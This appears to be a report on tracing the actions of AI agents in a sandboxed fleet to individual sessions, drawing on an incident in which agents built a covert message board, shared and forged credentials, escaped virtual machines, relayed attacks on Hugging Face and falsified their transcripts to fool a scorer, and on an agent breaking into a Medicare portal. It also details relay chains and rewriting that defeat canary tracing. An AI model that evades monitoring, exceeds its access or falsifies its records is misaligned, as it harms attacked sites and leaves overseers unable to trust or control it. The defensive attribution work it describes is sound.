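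The investigators' two main sources for these numbers were a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 agent transcripts, each covering one run. None of the numbers came from network logs. An agent posted a message by creating an Artifactory directory named with the message's text. These names were long and distinctive, so the investigators could search the transcripts for the tool call that created each one. The text served as a join key, much as an outside port does in a NAT log.

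The result depended heavily on which transcripts were available. OpenAI first provided about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Tests by both groups suggested that these covered only around 30 per cent of the relevant activity. OpenAI later searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's location, and found 1,196. This search could also have picked up agents that read the board without writing to it.

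To test the larger collection, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact tool call for 93 and believed they had found the right agent for six more. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. The sample supports this, though not conclusively. If the true share were exactly 95 per cent, a sample of 100 would still have at most one miss about 4 per cent of the time.

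The figure of 700 is less certain. It comes from an AI classifier that read the transcripts and flagged any agent that attacked Hugging Face or clearly supported the attack, such as by searching the web for leaked Hugging Face credentials. The count could include agents that never connected to Hugging Face. A count based on network records would leave those agents out, but it might include sandboxes that contacted Hugging Face for innocent reasons.

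The investigation had several other limits:

- OpenAI selected and supplied the data. Wijk and colleagues could request more but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- AI agents did most of the analysis, and the investigators found errors in their work. They expect that others remain.
- Some transcripts ended early, and container resets had erased parts of others. One agent came across messages that it had written before a reset and didn't remember sending.
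- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained further control over Artifactory. The investigators considered it unlikely that anyone had altered the messages, but couldn't rule it out.
- The transcripts didn't include the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent had checked a clock or received a dated reply.

In a test on about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 90 per cent within about a minute, but the worst was wrong by about nine hours. This is accurate enough to reconstruct the order of events over several days, but too coarse to match a tool call to a connection on a busy network. In the invented fleet, an error of up to 12 seconds either way gives a 24-second window, which would contain about 480 other connections to the registry.

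### Names that anyone could use

The agents on the board also had an attribution problem, because they signed messages with names they had chosen and any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent apologised for accidentally impersonating another, which had triggered an action that the other agent controlled.

Some agents responded by signing their messages cryptographically. Each published a public key beside its name, which others could use to check its later messages. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A valid signature proved that a message came from whoever held the key, but not which run that was, because no authority outside the board had linked the keys to runs. A platform's orchestrator supplies that link when it signs a session's token.

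Wijk and colleagues were at first unsure whether each name belonged to one agent. They became more confident after tracing messages to transcripts and finding that the names were usually consistent. An investigator with only the board would have had to trust the names.

### Altered transcripts

The transcripts weren't fully reliable. Many agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. They wrongly believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they tried to falsify the record of what they had done.

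Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. In one test, a command that should have printed `REAL` appears in the transcript with the output `SPOOFTEST`. The most advanced technique let an agent run a different command from the one in its transcript. All the cases they found were small tests, but they acknowledge that more skilful tampering would have been harder to detect. They found no agent that had succeeded in changing earlier entries by 13 July.

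OpenAI reports similar attempts but says that none it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts. OpenAI may mean that no agent edited the log itself. The agents had interfered with the software that ran their commands, so the log could have accurately recorded a false result. Alternatively, OpenAI may have a separate log that the outside investigators didn't use. The two reports don't give enough detail to decide between these explanations.

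A transcript with a false tool call can still identify the session, because it belongs to the same run, but it is weaker evidence of which command caused a connection. A log from outside the sandbox can expose the false call. If the transcript contains a harmless command that needs no network access, but the log has a connection to Hugging Face at the same moment, the investigator has reason to doubt the transcript.

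### Records that would have identified each sandbox

Three records could have connected Artifactory's activity to individual runs without a search through millions of words of transcripts: a separate credential for each run, a log linking the service's incoming requests to its outgoing fetches, and the host's record of which sandbox used which network interface.

For the package mirror in the invented fleet, they might contain the following (each entry spread over two lines):

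```
mirror, incoming   12:31:05.210  request=r-7731  account=s-4127
                   client=10.20.0.57:43310  path=/outside/file-a
mirror, outgoing   12:31:05.265  request=r-7731
                   from=10.40.0.8:55102  to=192.0.2.80:443
host h-03          12:00:00 to 12:47:05  session=s-4127
                   interface=veth58  address=10.20.0.57
```

If the administrator of the server at 192.0.2.80 complains, the operator uses the NAT log to trace the outside port to 10.40.0.8:55102. The operator then finds the mirror's outgoing entry with that address and port, and uses its request identifier to find the matching incoming entry. The account name in that entry identifies the session, and the host's record confirms that the request came from that session's sandbox.

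The request identifier matters because the mirror handles many requests at once. Suppose it receives 20 requests a second and starts each outside fetch within a tenth of a second of the request. If the operator had to match fetches to requests by time alone, an average of two other requests would also fit each fetch, and the true request would be the only candidate just 14 per cent of the time. The path of the requested file would often identify the right request, but not if several sandboxes had requested the same file.

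The incoming log would be especially useful for a message board like the one on Artifactory. Each message was the name of a new directory, so its text was part of the request that created it. If each run had used a separate credential, an ordinary access log would have recorded which run wrote each message. It could also have recorded which runs later listed the directory and so received the messages, but not which messages they acted on.

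Messages that agents exchange through a shared internal service don't appear in the logs of outside connections. One agent can write a message at noon and another can read it at two o'clock, with no connection between their sandboxes and no traffic to the internet. The operator can link the two agents only through the shared service's records.

Each of the three records depends on something that an agent might take over:

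| Record | What it establishes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Credential for each run | Whose credential came with a request | Agents share credentials or can forge them |
| Incoming requests joined to outgoing fetches | Which request caused a fetch | An agent runs its own code on the service |
| Host's interface record | Which sandbox contacted the service | An agent controls the host |

The first failure was realistic because agents posted credentials on the message board for others to use. If Artifactory had issued each run its own credential, an operator would still have had to compare the credential with the source address to detect borrowing.

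### When an agent controls the service

By the end of June, agents could run their own commands on Artifactory. Code on a service can open connections without receiving a request first, for example on a timer. The operator then has no incoming request to match to the logged outgoing connection and can attribute it only to the service. An agent with enough control can also change or delete the log entries.

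On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its tokens and forged an administrator token with it. Separate credentials for each run would not have preserved attribution, because anyone with the signing key can create a valid token in any run's name, and the log would show whichever name the forger chose. An operator can limit the damage by keeping the signing key off the service, which needs only the public key to check tokens.

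Six days later, agents in a separate evaluation, using a different model, found code and stolen key material that earlier agents had left on Artifactory, and used them to create a new administrator token. With a perfect log, an investigator could have identified the run that used the token on 19 July. To explain how that run got access, the investigator would also have needed to trace the files to the earlier runs that stored them. Both groups of agents contributed, so a report that named a single session would have been incomplete.

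The host's records were also at risk. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes, which made any interface record kept inside those machines unreliable. A record on the physical host outside could still have identified the agents. On 19 July, agents took over a machine that ran Artifactory and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used those credentials to change any monitoring records.

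### Relays outside the platform

Agents also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running in a container. They used it to run commands and send requests to Hugging Face. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised.

For this part of the route, even perfect records at OpenAI could have shown only which sandboxes contacted the customer's container and when, not what the container did next. An investigator would need the container's own logs for that, and the agents had full control inside it. If several agents were using the container at once, the investigator would also have to work out which agent issued each command. Hugging Face did recover useful evidence of this kind when it reconstructed the 17,600 actions from the agents' logs on a code sandbox.

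Some routes had several relays. On 26 May, in an unrelated research workload, agents set up a small proxy on Hugging Face's application hosting service, then used it to set up a second one under another account. A server that received a request from the second proxy would have recorded Hugging Face as the source. To trace the request to the run, an investigator would have needed logs from all three relays, meaning both proxies and the OpenAI web cache, which the agents had used to reach the proxies.

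Agents also had a third-party service take screenshots of web pages that requested data from other sites. The agents then read the data from the images. Those other sites would have logged the screenshot service's address, and OpenAI's outgoing traffic would not have included a connection to them.

The hardest route to follow ran through a public dataset on Hugging Face, where agents left commands. The machines they had compromised checked the dataset every five seconds, carried out any new commands and uploaded the results there. An agent's connection and a compromised machine's connection both ended at the dataset, and nothing in their addresses or ports linked them. An investigator could match a command with its result through the dataset's change history, but the history identifies the account that made each change, not the agent session. The agents were using other people's leaked credentials,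 so that account could belong to a victim.

Later, agents connected the customer's container at Modal to Hugging Face's private network. Some of the attack's traffic then came from an address on that network. An investigator who looked only at internal addresses could have mistaken this traffic for an employee's or an internal program's.

When a relay's logs are missing or unreliable, traffic volumes can sometimes replace them. On 12 July, an agent used Artifactory to download a 731 MB file to OpenAI's research environment. Separate network equipment on both sides of Artifactory could have recorded a transfer of about that size coming in and another going out to one sandbox. If no other sandbox received that much data at the time, the operator could have identified the run without relying on Artifactory's log. This wouldn't work for a credential or a short command, because a transfer of a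 few hundred bytes looks like thousands of others.

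## Tracing a session from the destination's side

The administrator of a site that an agent contacts has none of the platform's records. In the invented fleet, suppose the package registry's administrator finds that someone downloaded a file that should have been private, and her server logged this:

```
203.0.113.10 - - [05/Oct/2026:12:14:07 +0000]
  "GET /private/lib-2.1.tar.gz HTTP/1.1" 200 2457600
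```

Public registration records for the address will probably lead her to the platform or the cloud company that rents it the address. But the entry has no source port, so about 20 connections in the platform's NAT log would match it.

### What to log and what to send

*Logging Recommendations for Internet-Facing Servers* (Durand, Gashinsky and colleagues, 2011), published by the IETF as RFC 6302, recommends that servers that log incoming addresses also log the source port and a time accurate to the second. If the service uses several protocols or ports, the server should log the protocol and destination port too. The time matters because NATs reuse ports, and the server can't tell how soon a port will be reused. Durand and colleagues prefer UTC to local time with a time zone because the zone can get lost as people pass a report along.

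With those fields, the administrator could send the operator this:

```
source       203.0.113.10:61044
destination  198.51.100.20:443 (TCP)
time         2026-10-05T12:14:07Z, clock within 1 second of UTC
request      GET registry.example/private/lib-2.1.tar.gz
response     200, 2,457,600 bytes
```

The operator can then trace the connection through its port mappings. If several connections match, the path or response size can help. The administrator should leave out cookies and passwords, which would not help the search.

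O'Reilly found in 2018 that servers still rarely logged the source port. Many administrators don't know they might need it. Of the 16 server programs whose documentation he checked, 13 could log the port, but two of them only with verbose or audit logging, which makes logs much larger and can slow the server down. Only OpenSSH offered the port in a default log format. Administrators of the web servers Apache and nginx have to change the format themselves, which can break scripts that read the logs. O'Reilly suggests writing the port to a separate log to avoid that.

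Storage is a weak reason not to log the port if the software can add a field for it. The port takes about six bytes per entry, or roughly 10 MB a day for the fleet's 1.7 million daily connections to the registry.

Tracing is harder when a load balancer or a protection service accepts the client's connection and opens another one to the web server, because the server then logs a port that the load balancer chose. If the administrator sends that port to the agent platform, the operator will find no mapping or, worse, an unrelated one. Durand and colleagues therefore also apply their advice to load balancers. O'Reilly suggests that the load balancer pass the original port to the server in a `Forwarded` header, because logging every connection at the load balancer could fill the log with attack traffic.

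### Canaries in the agent's reading

A site owner without a source port can still use the content of her own replies. The protocol in *Who Owns This Agent?* relies on *canaries*, distinctive signals that someone plants in text so that someone else can search for them later. An *authority*, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, acts for the site owner. A *vendor* is a company that hosts language models and logs what its customers' agents send to them. The protocol has four steps:

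1. The authority draws up a list of *n* possible canaries that would look natural in the content. The researchers call this list the universe.
2. It picks *k* of them at random, keeps the choice secret, and places them where the agent will read them. If the agent accepts messages, the authority can reply to it directly. Otherwise, it has to predict which pages or files the agent will visit and set up an alert for when the agent reads them.
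3. It sends the *k* canaries, a narrow time window and a threshold *m* to each participating vendor.
4. Each vendor searches the sessions active in that window and ranks those that contain at least *m* of the canaries. It can then act on the account itself or return the candidates to the authority.

The simplest canary is a unique string, such as the reference code `RMA-7T4Q19`. One is enough, so *k* and *m* are both 1. If an operator might rewrite incoming text to remove such strings, the authority can instead use *semantic* canaries, which are properties that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood or the type of web page. The vendor detects these with a trained classifier.

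The protocol needs no network identity because the canary travels back to the agent with the content. NAT, proxies and relays change the addresses on the way, but they must still deliver the reply for the agent to use it. If the agent then passes the text to a hosted model, the vendor has a copy linked to the account that made the call. A watermark in the agent's own writing can identify the model but not which of its customers was using it.

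A string can also serve as a canary after the event. The researchers count any sufficiently long piece of the agent's input as a canary if it is unique within the search window. A registry that puts a fresh random code in each download's file name could therefore trace a past download if the vendor still has its logs and the agent's installer printed the name.

### How often the wrong session matches

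Random strings rarely match by accident. The six characters after `RMA-` can take 36⁶ (about 2.2 billion) values. If a million sessions in the window each contained one random code in the same format, the expected number of accidental matches would be 0.0005.

Semantic canaries are much less distinctive, because plenty of ordinary sessions involve an angry caller or a shopping page. A session matches falsely if it happens to contain at least *m* of the *k* chosen properties. If each property appeared independently with probability *p*, the chance would be:

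```
P(false match) = sum, for i from m to k, of
                 C(k,i) × p^i × (1 - p)^(k - i)
```

Here C(k,i) is the number of ways to choose *i* properties from *k*. In the researchers' tests with a hacking agent, the classifiers detected an average of 6.3 of 28 properties in unmarked sessions, so *p* was about 0.225. For *k* = 5 and *m* = 4, the formula gives 1.1 per cent. The measured rate was 3.6 per cent, probably because some properties tend to occur together. The researchers rely on measured rates rather than assuming independence.

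They tested conversational agents, web-scraping agents, and agents that attacked practice websites. The table shows results with five semantic canaries. The last column applies the false-match rate to the other 399 sessions in the invented fleet.

| | Conversations | Web pages | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries required (*m*) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Marked sessions found | 96.4% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| Found after general rewording | 83.1% | 96.2% | 92.9% |
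| Found after targeted rewriting | 19.2% | 93.9% | 71.4% |
| Unmarked sessions that matched | 1.5% | 10.6% | 3.6% |
| Expected false matches in the fleet | 6 | 42 | 14 |

A stricter threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones. With seven canaries and a threshold of six, the web test falsely matched 0.23 per cent of unmarked pages and found 76.7 per cent of marked ones. That false-match rate would give about one false match in the fleet, but about 230 at a vendor with 100,000 sessions in the window. An authority that knows the source address can avoid many of these false matches by asking only the platform behind it.

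These results may be somewhat optimistic. The conversations were synthetic, and the marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifiers more text to work with. The false-match rate for hacking comes from only 150 sessions. The researchers acknowledge that, for that test, they chose the classifiers' sensitivity after seeing how each setting performed.

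### Evading the search

An operator who wants to hide can put a program between the internet and the model to rewrite everything the agent reads. The operator may know the whole universe of canaries, but not which ones the authority chose. Suppose the program always removes the same *s* properties. The vendor then fails to find the session if the program removes at least *k* − *m* + 1 of the chosen ones:

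```
P(no match) = sum, for i from k - m + 1 to k, of
              C(s,i) × C(n - s, k - i) / C(n,k)
```

The conversation test had 30 properties. With *k* = 5 and *m* = 3, a program would escape 19 per cent of the time if it removed 10 of them and half the time if it removed 15. It would have to remove 28 to be certain of escaping.

The targeted rewriting in the table was more effective than this suggests, because the program looked for every property in the universe and replaced those it found. It hid about four-fifths of the conversations. In a separate test with nine canaries per conversation, similar rewriting lost 28 per cent of the names and 27 per cent of the numbers, and it more than doubled the length of the messages. An operator can also discard every session that contains too many of the listed properties. In the tests, this would have discarded between 43 and 84 per cent of ordinary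 traffic.

A platform that isn't trying to hide is easier to trace, because plain strings are enough if they reach the model. The researchers recovered every string that did. However, software often removes hidden parts of a page before the model sees it. When the researchers added a program that stripped tracking codes, 90 per cent of the strings in file names survived, but only 24 per cent of those in the pages' metadata did.

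### When canaries fail

The search finds nothing if the agent never reads the canary or if the agent's operator hosts the model. It also requires vendors to keep their logs long enough and agree to answer. The researchers claim that the search can scale to large vendors. This is plausible because search time grew in proportion to the number of documents, but they tested its speed on no more than 13,000 documents.

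A correct match can also point to the wrong session. If the canary is on a public page, a search engine's agent might read it too, so the site should generate a new string for each visitor. Agents may pass strings to one another, as the OpenAI agents did with credentials on their message board. The vendor could then find the same string in hundreds of sessions and would have to look for the earliest.

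If all 400 sandboxes share one account with the model vendor, the vendor may be able to identify only the platform and the time of the model call. The platform would then have to search its own transcripts for the string, which it could have done if the authority had asked it first.

### Making sessions distinguishable from outside

An operator can save site owners much of this work by sending something that distinguishes one customer or session from another. The main options differ in who could forge the information and who could remove it:

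| Method | What it can identify | Who could forge it | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated IPv4 address | Customer, or session with assignment times | Someone who controls the platform's routing | Any relay |
| IPv6 address per sandbox | Session, if the address is never reused | Another sandbox, unless the host checks | Any relay |
| `Forwarded` header | Whatever the operator puts in it | Any client or proxy that can write the request | Any proxy that can read the request |
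| PROXY protocol | Connection, and so its session | Anyone the receiver accepts it from | The next proxy |
| Web Bot Auth | Operator, unless it uses narrower keys | Anyone with the private key | The client, or a proxy that can read the request |

Dedicated addresses work with encrypted traffic and appear in almost every server's log. If each customer has one, the site owner can block that customer without blocking the rest of the fleet. But IPv4 addresses are scarce, and giving each of 400 sandboxes its own would take 400 of them.

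A standard IPv6 network has 2⁶⁴ addresses, about 18 billion billion, so the platform could give every session a new one without ever reusing any. It could then match a complaint to a session by address, without a port or an exact time. This works only for destinations that support IPv6, and many sites treat a whole IPv6 network as a single client. If the platform has an egress proxy, the proxy must make each outgoing connection from the session's own address and not share connections between sessions.

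The `Forwarded` header can contain an invented identifier, such as `for=_q7Zk2`, instead of an address, but a proxy has to decrypt HTTPS traffic to add the header. The proxy must also remove any `Forwarded` header that sandboxed code has set. The site owner should trust the header only on requests from the operator's known addresses.

The PROXY protocol puts similar information at the start of a TCP connection, before encryption begins, so the proxy doesn't have to decrypt anything:

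```
PROXY TCP4 10.20.0.57 198.51.100.20 41822 443
```

A newer binary version also has a field for a connection identifier. But an ordinary web server would reject this line as a malformed request, so both sides have to agree to use it in advance. It therefore suits a partner's server or traffic between the layers of one company's network, but not the open internet.

*Web Bot Auth* is a proposal for automated clients to sign their web requests, using an IETF standard called HTTP Message Signatures. The operator publishes its public keys at a web address. Each request contains headers like these (shortened):

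```
Signature-Agent: "https://agents.fleet.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent");
  created=1791202447;expires=1791202507;
  keyid="k-17";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:MEQCIB...:
```

The site fetches the key and checks the signature. The signature covers the site's host name (`@authority`) and the operator's address, so a copy doesn't work on another site. In this example, it also expires after a minute. If all 400 sandboxes use one key, it identifies only the operator. A key for each customer or session would be more precise, but the operator would have to publish many more keys. The operator should also keep the private key in a decrypting proxy, out of the agents' reach. A missing signature proves little, since an agent that wants to hide can leave its requests unsigned.

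### The privacy objection

A shared address gives users some privacy, because a site can't use it to tell one user's agent from another's. An identifier that stayed the same for a whole session would work like a cookie that the user couldn't delete. If a user's agent visited a clinic's site and then an employer's, the two sites could compare logs and discover that the same session had visited both. An identifier that lasted across sessions would let them build a profile over months.

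People have raised this objection even to port logging. After the revelations about government surveillance, a message in the IETF Internet Area Mailing List's *Logging Recommendations for Internet-Facing Servers* (2014) reported concerns about RFC 6302. O'Reilly replies that logging an address and a port poses no apparent extra risk over logging the address alone. This is reasonable for most sites, because a port usually changes with each connection and only the NAT's operator can trace it to a user. It is less convincing for anyone who fears that the authorities will obtain both the site's logs and the NAT operator's, since the port lets them match the two.

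Li and colleagues warn that giving long-lived identities to short-lived agents could harm privacy, and they call for research on disclosing as little as possible. They don't specify a mechanism, but an operator could build one that works like a port. For each request, the proxy could calculate an identifier with a *keyed hash*, a function that nobody can reproduce without the operator's secret key:

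```
identifier = keyed_hash(secret, session + site + hour)
```

The registry would receive the same identifier for all of a session's requests within one hour, so it could block that session alone. The session's identifiers in the next hour or at another site would look unrelated. To answer a complaint, the operator would repeat the calculation for every session that ran in that hour, perhaps 800 in the invented fleet, to find the match. The proxy could send the identifier in a header that the Web Bot Auth signature covers, so nobody could change it without invalidating the signature.

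A stricter version would use a new random value for every connection. The registry then couldn't link connections or block an individual session. The operator would have to store about 17 million values a day, or roughly 280 MB at 16 bytes each, plus the session each one belonged to. Neither version protects a user whose agent logs in to a site or accepts its cookies.

Both versions depend on the operator's honesty because the site owner can't check whether the operator named the right session. An operator that wanted to protect a customer or itself could name a different session or claim to have lost the key. The operator could publish a daily hash of its assignment records, which would let an auditor detect later changes but not records that were false from the start. The canary protocol has the same weakness because it assumes an honest vendor, an assumption that is most doubtful when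 the vendor's own agent caused the harm.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending, and the portal had refused some of its requests. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents that the government released to parliament:

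| Australian Eastern Standard Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the break-in and at least 29 more to report it. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the discovery on 11 August and the whole delay at 84 days, counting from 18 June. In UTC, the agent got in on 18 June and OpenAI sent its email on 9 September, 83 days later. The count of 84 mixes two time zones, the kind of error that RFC 6302's preference for UTC should prevent.

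The tracing started from OpenAI's side. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the company began a review of "misaligned model activity" after the July incidents. The review covered billions of evaluation and training runs and found activity on several Australian government sites. None of the published accounts mentions addresses, ports or proxy logs, so it isn't clear whether network records played any part. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wants investigators to examine why the government's systems failed to detect the breach.

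Better identifiers in the traffic might have helped the agency check OpenAI's account afterwards, but they would not have helped while the agency hadn't noticed anything wrong, and they could not have shortened the final month, when OpenAI already knew. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, whereas Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system* lists credentials among what the agent retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more after sending the email, or one of the accounts may be wrong. The passages of the email quoted by Information Age and by TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* describe the flaw but don't include a source address, port or time of access, though OpenAI did offer supporting evidence.

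OpenAI reported a second case much faster after learning of it. Cybernews reports that an agent accessed non-public fire statistics at the New South Wales parks service, probably in June. OpenAI reviewed the incident for 48 hours after becoming aware of it and notified Australia's cyber security agency on 1 October, more than three months after the access. In either case, a site that deletes its logs after 60 days would have had no logs of the access left to search, even if it had recorded every source port.
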